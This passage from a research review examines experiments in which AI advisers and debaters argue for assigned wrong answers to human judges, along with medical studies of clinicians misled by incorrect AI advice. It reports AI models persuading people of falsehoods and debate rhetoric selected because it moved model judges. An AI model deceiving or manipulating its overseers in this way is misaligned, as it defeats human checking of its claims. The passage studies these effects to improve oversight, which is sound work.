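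In the first experiment, students rated the adviser that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% still took its advice in the fifth conversation. They were unsure whether it had made mistakes or had instructions to mislead them.

### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 adults recruited online talked either to GPT-5 or to another participant. It used only 24 of the 30 questions. The human advisers had also answered these questions but had no special knowledge, so the experiment did not compare AI with human experts. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI adviser's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%.

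A perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped people, perhaps because people often defended right answers badly. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they had the right answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser supported a true claim by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

In the fifth conversation, people switched to a human adviser's answer 65% of the time when it was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. They switched to GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Discrimination, the first rate minus the second, was therefore 0.32 with human advisers and 0.15 with GPT-5, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). These figures cover only people who had started with the opposite answer, so they are not directly comparable with those from earlier consultancy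 experiments.

Human advisers did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer after choosing the right one themselves. They persuaded 26% of people in those cases, compared with 43% when they had believed the wrong answer. People seem to lie badly, as GPT-4 did in the New York experiment. This is another reason to think that experiments in which advisers are assigned wrong answers to defend overstate how well judges catch real mistakes.

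### When the truth had an advantage

To find out when a right answer is easier to argue for, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI adviser disagreed with the participant. They used only first conversations and those fifth conversations in which the adviser was right half of the time, so that participants could not tell from its record whether it was right on the current question. Participants switched to the adviser's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% of the time when it was wrong.

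This ten-point gap depended on how confident people were at the start. Jones and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the conversations, which gives these estimates:

| Initial confidence | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to a wrong one | Advantage of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 1 point |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 17 points |

Most of the change comes from people who started with the right answer. As their confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the share who give up that answer falls by 22 percentage points. Among people who started with a wrong answer, the share who switch falls by only six points, which could be due to chance.

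The confidence scale ran from 0% to 100%, and Jones and colleagues treated 0% as a pure guess. On that reading, a person who chose 50% was about 75% sure of being right. Some participants may instead have chosen 50% to mean that they had no idea, so the figures at 50% may combine both groups.

Stubbornness alone cannot explain the pattern, because confident people held on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones. But those who were right also heard different arguments from those who were wrong. The AI argued for a falsehood to people with the right answer, and it made false statements in 94% of those conversations, compared with 7% when it argued for the truth. Unsure people usually accepted the same kind of false argument. When students in the third experiment saw only the adviser's answer and got no feedback, they switched to wrong answers about as readily as to right ones. The truth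 therefore seems to have had an advantage only when people heard an argument and could tell what was wrong with it.

Subject knowledge should have this effect, but nobody measured what the confident people knew. A correct answer to a two-option question can be a lucky guess, and high confidence was a poor sign of knowledge on these questions. People were wrong in 45% of the cases where they were at least 90% confident.

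Experimenters would therefore gain little by using confidence to pick judges. Suppose 55 of 100 confident judges start with the right answer and an AI argues against each judge's initial answer. At the rates in the table, 22 of the 55 would keep the right answer and about 35 of the other 45 would switch to it, so the group's accuracy would rise only from 55% to about 57%.

A judge's knowledge probably matters most when the correct answer seems wrong. One question was whether 0.999..., with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, but the adviser was more persuasive when it denied this. Someone who has studied mathematics has probably seen a proof, while a student relying on intuition has little reason to believe the two are equal.

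The pooled analysis was exploratory, and some of the truth's advantage came from GPT-4.5 conceding. It conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a falsehood, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for the truth. Nearly half of its concessions concerned one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the correct answer is day 9. Without the 12 concessions in the pooled conversations, the average advantage of the truth is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and the link with confidence is slightly stronger.

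### What people said they had studied

After the conversations, participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic, probability theory, ethics and public policy. The scale had five steps, from "none" to "advanced", which meant a college major or professional experience. The analysis used only the ratings for physics, logic and probability theory, because no questions were about ethics or public policy. Participants chose "none" in 19% of the ratings and "advanced" in 3%.

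People who reported more study of a subject were slightly more confident and more accurate when they first answered questions in it. They were not significantly harder to persuade in physics (p = 0.65), in logic (p = 0.92) or in all three subjects combined (p = 0.40). On probability questions they were easier to persuade (p = 0.036), but with three subjects tested separately, one such result could easily be chance.

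Jones and colleagues suggest that a willingness to think carefully may help people resist persuasion more than subject expertise does. In the first three experiments, people who said they enjoy demanding thinking were less likely to switch answers, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on that scale. The researchers tested ten scales, and after a correction for the number of tests, this one's effect on people's answers was marginal (p = 0.054). Its effect on their confidence was clearer (p = 0.009). Both the thinking scale and the study ratings are self-reports, and a significant result for one and a null result for the other do not show that their effects differ.

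The null result for self-reported study is weak evidence about experts, partly because so few participants were close to being experts. The study ratings were also only weakly related to knowledge of the answers, so they were unlikely to predict whether people could defend those answers. If the published coefficient is for one step on the scale, people with advanced study would have been only about seven percentage points more accurate than people with none. Everyday intuition fails on these puzzles, and years of coursework may not help much with one such as the balloon in a car.

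The choice of questions removed much of the remaining difference. The researchers picked questions for discussion so that each participant had initially answered about half of them correctly, whatever their overall score. A physics student who had done well would still have spent about half of the conversations on questions they had got wrong.

The tests also measured resistance to persuasion in general. A physicist should resist an adviser who is wrong and give way to one who is right, and these two effects can cancel out in a measure of overall resistance. To find out whether studying a subject helps people judge, the researchers would need to compare the truth's advantage among people who have studied it more and less, as they did for confidence.

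People also rated how much they had studied the subject after the conversations. Many had just watched an AI criticize their answers on physics or probability in detail, and some had also seen that they were wrong, which may have lowered their ratings. Experimenters can avoid this by checking qualifications beforehand, as studies of doctors do.

The answer key could also penalize people who know the subject. In one question, a quarter and a second coin, either a quarter or a penny, are dropped in a river. Someone pulls out a quarter, and the key gives 2/3 as the chance that the coin still in the river is also a quarter. This is correct only if the second coin was equally likely to be a quarter or a penny, and the question does not include that assumption. A student of probability might notice this and become less sure of the answer marked correct.

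### Rating each problem separately

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people whether they could solve each problem, which is a more direct question than how much they have studied. The study recruited 125 people with school-level mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Few participants could check the solutions themselves, but they knew enough to follow some of the explanations.

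People who saw only the AI's answer accepted 60% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, a discrimination (the difference between the two rates) of 0.06. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted 74% and 58%. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 68% and 47%, a discrimination of 0.21. Palod and colleagues conclude that only showing both sides really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the model's full written reasoning also had a discrimination of 0.21, and about 200 judgments in each group are too few to rank the explanations reliably.

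Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution at once, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. Those who said they knew it judged the AI's answer correctly 62% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, though these figures probably rest on a few dozen judgments or fewer per group. Those who said they could not solve it were right 47% to 59% of the time. Still, ratings of a specific problem seem to have been more informative than the general ratings of study in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People who said they knew the solution had to give their own answer first, so they could simply compare it with the AI's.

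### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

Advisers in the studies above mostly worked alone. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric can sway a judge who also hears the other side. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had thought guilty. Each debater presented some facts, made its accusation and replied to the other. The judges were 369 adults from 35 countries. Each read one debate without seeing the story (a hidden-text design).

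In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, a necklace disappears from a bed during a party. Marks in the carpet point to the thief, a guest in high heels. The other debater accuses a colonel whose baggy suit has pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

Liu and colleagues made one plain version of each debate and 16 versions in which they had rewritten one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a weakness in human judgment. There were four kinds of manipulation:

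- anchoring, which tied later arguments to the facts that the debater had presented first
- verbosity, which made the argument longer and added another supporting reason
- fallacies, such as treating one event as the cause of another because it happened earlier
- jargon, which used legal or technical language to sound authoritative

Judges chose the first speaker's side 66.9% of the time when the manipulation favoured that side and 49.7% of the time when it favoured the second speaker's. Liu and colleagues report half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, as the average shift towards the favoured side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points, p = 0.002). The estimates for the separate manipulations ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own.

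In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker's side 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when a manipulation favoured it. Rhetoric therefore seems to have helped the second speaker a great deal but not the first. However, only 72 judges read plain debates, so the margin of error is about ten points. The true rate could lie midway between the rates for debates manipulated in favour of each speaker, as the researchers assumed in their statistical model.

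### Debates selected for moving a model judge

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge each manipulated debate and compared the verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept a debate only if at least one model had moved towards the manipulated side and none had moved away from it. Otherwise they generated it again.

The 8.6-point shift was therefore measured with rhetoric that had already worked on a model. Untested rhetoric would probably move people less. The selected debates are a better guide to what a debater could do if it tried out arguments on a model before using them on people. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a similar advantage by picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments, and training a debater against a model judge could have the same effect.

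Selection also makes it harder to say what moved the judges. A regenerated debate could differ from the original in more than its rhetoric, for example by explaining a clue more clearly, whereas the plain arguments were not selected for persuasiveness. Some of the shift may therefore come from better arguments, especially with verbosity, which added a supporting reason. A fairer comparison would select plain arguments the same way, keeping only rewrites that had moved a model.

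A manipulation could pass the test by chance, without working even on models. Suppose it has no effect, three of the six models initially favour each side, and each model changes its verdict at random 10% of the time. The chance that all three models on the manipulated side stay there is 0.9³, or 73%, and the chance that at least one of the others joins them is 27%. Each debate therefore has a 20% chance of passing, and a researcher who kept regenerating it would need about five attempts on average. Any debates that passed by luck would have diluted the effect on people.

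### Experience with debates and detective stories

Before reading the debate, judges reported their experience of judging and taking part in debates, and their familiarity with detective stories and puzzles. After giving a verdict, they also rated their familiarity with spotting bias and rhetoric. None of these ratings predicted better accuracy or consistently predicted resistance to the manipulation.

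Judges who were very familiar with detective stories identified the culprit 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those with low familiarity (p = 0.048). This is weak evidence that experience made judges worse, because Liu and colleagues were exploring four measures of experience and two outcomes and didn't correct for the number of tests. If experience had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. One more correct verdict among the 86 very familiar judges would probably have raised this p-value above 0.05.

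Knowing a genre is also different from knowing a subject. A chemist knows facts that help answer the next chemistry question, but someone who has read a hundred mysteries still doesn't know who took this necklace. At best, they know how such stories tend to work, and the debaters had already chosen which clues to mention. The judges were more like science-fiction readers judging a debate about a hidden QuALITY story than experts checking a claim in their own field.

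Judges' accuracy was also close to chance, which left little for experience to predict. The published figures imply that about 52% of all judges, and about 51% of those who read plain debates, chose the culprit. Human judges of debates about QuALITY stories they could not read were right 84% to 88% of the time. Those judges had verified quotations and much more practice, while the debaters arguing about the detective stories had to follow a plan that fixed which facts they could use. If debates do not contain enough information to identify the culprit, even an excellent judge of arguments will score about 50%.

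Judges did better when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63%, compared with 41%), which Liu and colleagues attribute to the speaking order. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could also arise because the first two stories were easier.

Judges whose explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else, and Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence. In *The Diamond Necklace*, however, the marks in the carpet were the main physical clue against the culprit. Judges who found her guilty would naturally mention them, so their explanations may only restate the verdict. In the story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

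Judges who correctly said which side had used biased arguments were less likely to have chosen that side (48%, compared with 63%). But they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to find bias in a case they have rejected. These judges were also no better at identifying the culprit. Even in the plain debates, 49% of judges reported noticing bias.

### Confidence before and after the arguments

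Judges' confidence did not indicate their accuracy in the detective debates. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In the manipulated debates, more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side (p = 0.048).

Jones and colleagues measured participants' confidence before anyone had tried to persuade them, when it could reflect what they knew. Liu and colleagues measured it after the verdict, when it could also reflect how persuasive the winning side had been. Confidence before and after persuasion can differ greatly. On the fifth question of the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after they talked to the adviser, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

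## Medical specialists given wrong AI advice

There appears to be no debate or consultancy experiment that gives specialists and lay people the same arguments about questions in the specialists' field, though one may exist. Michael and colleagues instead hid a text from the judges, and Liu and colleagues asked judges to rate their own experience.

The closest comparison comes from medicine, where researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice, usually presented as coming from an AI, and compared doctors of different specialties or levels of experience. These studies differ from consultancy in several ways. The doctor often receives a diagnosis without an argument, and nobody argues for another answer. The doctor can also see the scan or photograph, whereas a judge in a hidden-text design cannot check the story. The advice is usually right in most cases, but in consultancy it is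 right in only half. The image-reading systems are outdated, and in some studies the researchers made up the advice, so the results are evidence about doctors, not about what AI can do now.

### Radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients. The internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each case came with an X-ray, a short history and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The stated source made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

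Radiologists were about 40 percentage points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians were about 38 points more accurate. This gap is a poor measure of judgment, so the similar figures don't show that the radiologists' training gave them no protection. The gap equals *a* − (1 − *w*), where *a* and *w* are the rates at which doctors accept right and wrong advice, so it grows whenever they accept either kind more often.

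Gaube and colleagues also report how many doctors accepted both pieces of wrong advice and how many rejected both. The other doctors must have accepted exactly one, so the remaining rows of this table can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
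| Wrong-side acceptance rate | 50% | 62% |
| Acceptance rate for right advice | 90% | 75% |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The two groups had similar gaps because they were about equally inclined to agree. The radiologists were much better at choosing what to agree with, accepting fewer wrong diagnoses and more right ones. The difference in how often the groups accepted wrong diagnoses has a margin of error of about nine points and is based on only eight cases. Gaube and colleagues analysed the groups separately and did not test whether wrong advice affected one more than the other.

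Doctors got credit for rejecting a wrong diagnosis even if their alternative was also wrong, so the scoring was close to that of a consultancy experiment. The radiologists still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses.

Nobody in this experiment worked without advice, so some of those errors might have happened anyway. Another study of chest X-rays, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had the same radiologists look for lung cancer with and without AI results. Wrong AI results led them to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Their false-negative rate rose from 2.7% without AI results to between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. Their false-positive rate rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5% when the AI reported an abnormality that was not there.

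### Starting higher or losing less

Specialists might do better than others under wrong advice because they are right more often to begin with and because they may give up fewer of their right answers. To separate these effects, suppose a doctor follows the advice in a share *s* of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise relies on their own judgment, which is right with probability *u*. Accuracy is then *s* + (1 − *s*)*u* with right advice and (1 − *s*)*u* with wrong advice, so the difference is *s*.

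Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for breast scans. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), 11 of the radiologists were inexperienced, 11 were moderately experienced and five were very experienced, averaging more than 15 years.

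| Group | Accuracy, right advice | Accuracy, wrong advice | Follows advice regardless (*s*) | Own judgment right (*u*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: internal and emergency physicians | 75% | 38% | 38% | 61% |
| Chest X-rays: radiologists | 90% | 50% | 40% | 84% |
| Mammograms: inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Mammograms: moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
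| Mammograms: very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

On chest X-rays, the radiologists' whole advantage in the model comes from better judgment of their own, since they followed the advice blindly about as often as the other physicians did. On mammograms, the very experienced readers had better judgment and also followed the suggestions blindly less often. If they had followed them as often as the inexperienced readers did, they would have scored about 29% with wrong advice instead of 45.5%, so better judgment alone explains only about nine points of their 26-point lead.

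The last two columns are estimates from a crude model. It assumes that the cases with wrong advice were as hard as the others. It also assumes that whether doctors follow the advice doesn't depend on what they know, but they probably follow it mostly when they are unsure. Doctors who know more are unsure less often, so a higher *u* would itself lower *s*.

Dratsch and colleagues report one comparison that supports a real difference in susceptibility. When the supposed AI suggested too high a category, it raised inexperienced readers' ratings significantly more than those of moderately experienced (p = 0.044) or very experienced readers (p = 0.009). All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so the most experienced readers were not simply ignoring the AI. These readers still rejected the correct category in about 18% of cases, though some of these may be disagreements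 with the answer key, as with GPQA's expert validators.

To see how much accuracy readers lose when advice is wrong, a study also needs to measure their accuracy without advice. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did this with nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. The table shows how often readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

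| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The three groups started with equal accuracy, so higher initial accuracy cannot explain the later differences. These results support the second effect, that experienced readers lose less accuracy when an AI misleads them. But each group's 30 readings seem to come from only three people, and one unusually trusting beginner could account for much of the beginners' fall in accuracy. The figures also cover only false alarms. A reader who ignored the AI would score the same as the very experienced group, but would get no help from the AI's correct findings.

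### Lay people, medical students and family doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these studies to include lay people. A version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The study tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, but the two groups did different tasks. Lay people decided whether a photograph showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Physicians had to name the skin condition themselves and could enter up to three possibilities.

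An image classifier supplied the diagnoses, and some participants also saw an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. GPT-4V received the diagnosis and had to explain it, even when the diagnosis was wrong, much like a consultant with an assigned answer. In one case, it described an unusual but harmless mole as asymmetrical and irregular, terms that match warning signs of melanoma.

Lay people were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI, which was right on ten of each person's 12 images. These are the changes in their accuracy:

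| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanation strengthened the AI's influence both when it was right and when it was wrong. People who saw it gained 7.7 points overall, but only because the AI was usually right. If people had been helped and misled at the same rates, an AI that was right half the time would have lowered their accuracy by about four points. The explanation would stop helping once the AI was right less than 61% of the time, though people might learn to trust such an AI less.

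Wrong advice had no significant effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, which they call a "cognitive firewall". In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, while a lay person may use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

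This account is reasonable, but the scores support it only weakly. The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could rarely have replaced a right answer. Replacing a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not have lowered their accuracy. The physicians also made limited use of right advice. With AI, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases. They therefore put its right diagnosis first less than half the time, although they more often included it among their three possibilities. What looks like resistance to errors may partly have been a general reluctance to follow the AI.

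To compare levels of training, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Participants counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. Deferential participants were about seven percentage points more common among the students than among the physicians (p = 0.037), and were also more common among people with less expertise in skin disease (p = 0.005). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department at Columbia (DBMI), concludes that resilience grew directly with clinical experience.

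However, the classification does not distinguish people who follow bad advice from people who do not know the answer. Suppose someone has an 11.5% chance of naming each condition unaided and faces two cases in which the AI is wrong. Even without seeing the AI's answers, this person would miss both cases 78% of the time. They would then count as deferential if the AI was also right in every case they got right. A group that knows less will therefore contain more "deferential" people even if it trusts the AI no more than other groups do. The deferential physicians did have much lower unaided accuracy than the rest. The comparison with students may only reflect that people with more training have higher unaided accuracy.

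Physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. With a written explanation, the share classed as deferential rose by 19 percentage points. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, but it was measured after a second decision. Physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first made that decision with the diagnosis hidden, while the others made it with the diagnosis visible.

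### Advice with reasons attached

Explanations made lay people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but they may not affect specialists the same way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats. This setup was close to open consultancy, because GPT-4 chose the diagnosis it defended.

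When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis 30% of the time if it explained its reasoning step by step, and 25% to 31% of the time if it gave little or no explanation. The reasoning does not seem to have made its mistakes more persuasive to specialists. A third format listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and radiologists adopted a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Seeing alternatives did not protect them from GPT-4's mistakes here, though all five diagnoses came from the same adviser and no opponent argued against any of them. GPT-4 was also wrong on different numbers of cases in each format, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

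Step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI and by 7.2 points compared with the brief diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors find the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), which accounts for part of the improvement. On cases where its diagnoses and explanations were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference.

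A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training in using AI protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

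| | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians given flawed recommendations were right on only about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

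Medical and AI training together did not fully protect the doctors in this trial from wrong advice. The trial cannot show how much either kind of training helped, because every participant had both and the researchers did not compare levels of expertise. Half of the recommendations in the flawed set contained errors, just as a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time in a consultancy experiment. If lay people had read the same cases and recommendations, and both groups had only to accept or reject each diagnosis, the trial would have come close to the missing comparison between expert and lay judges in consultancy.
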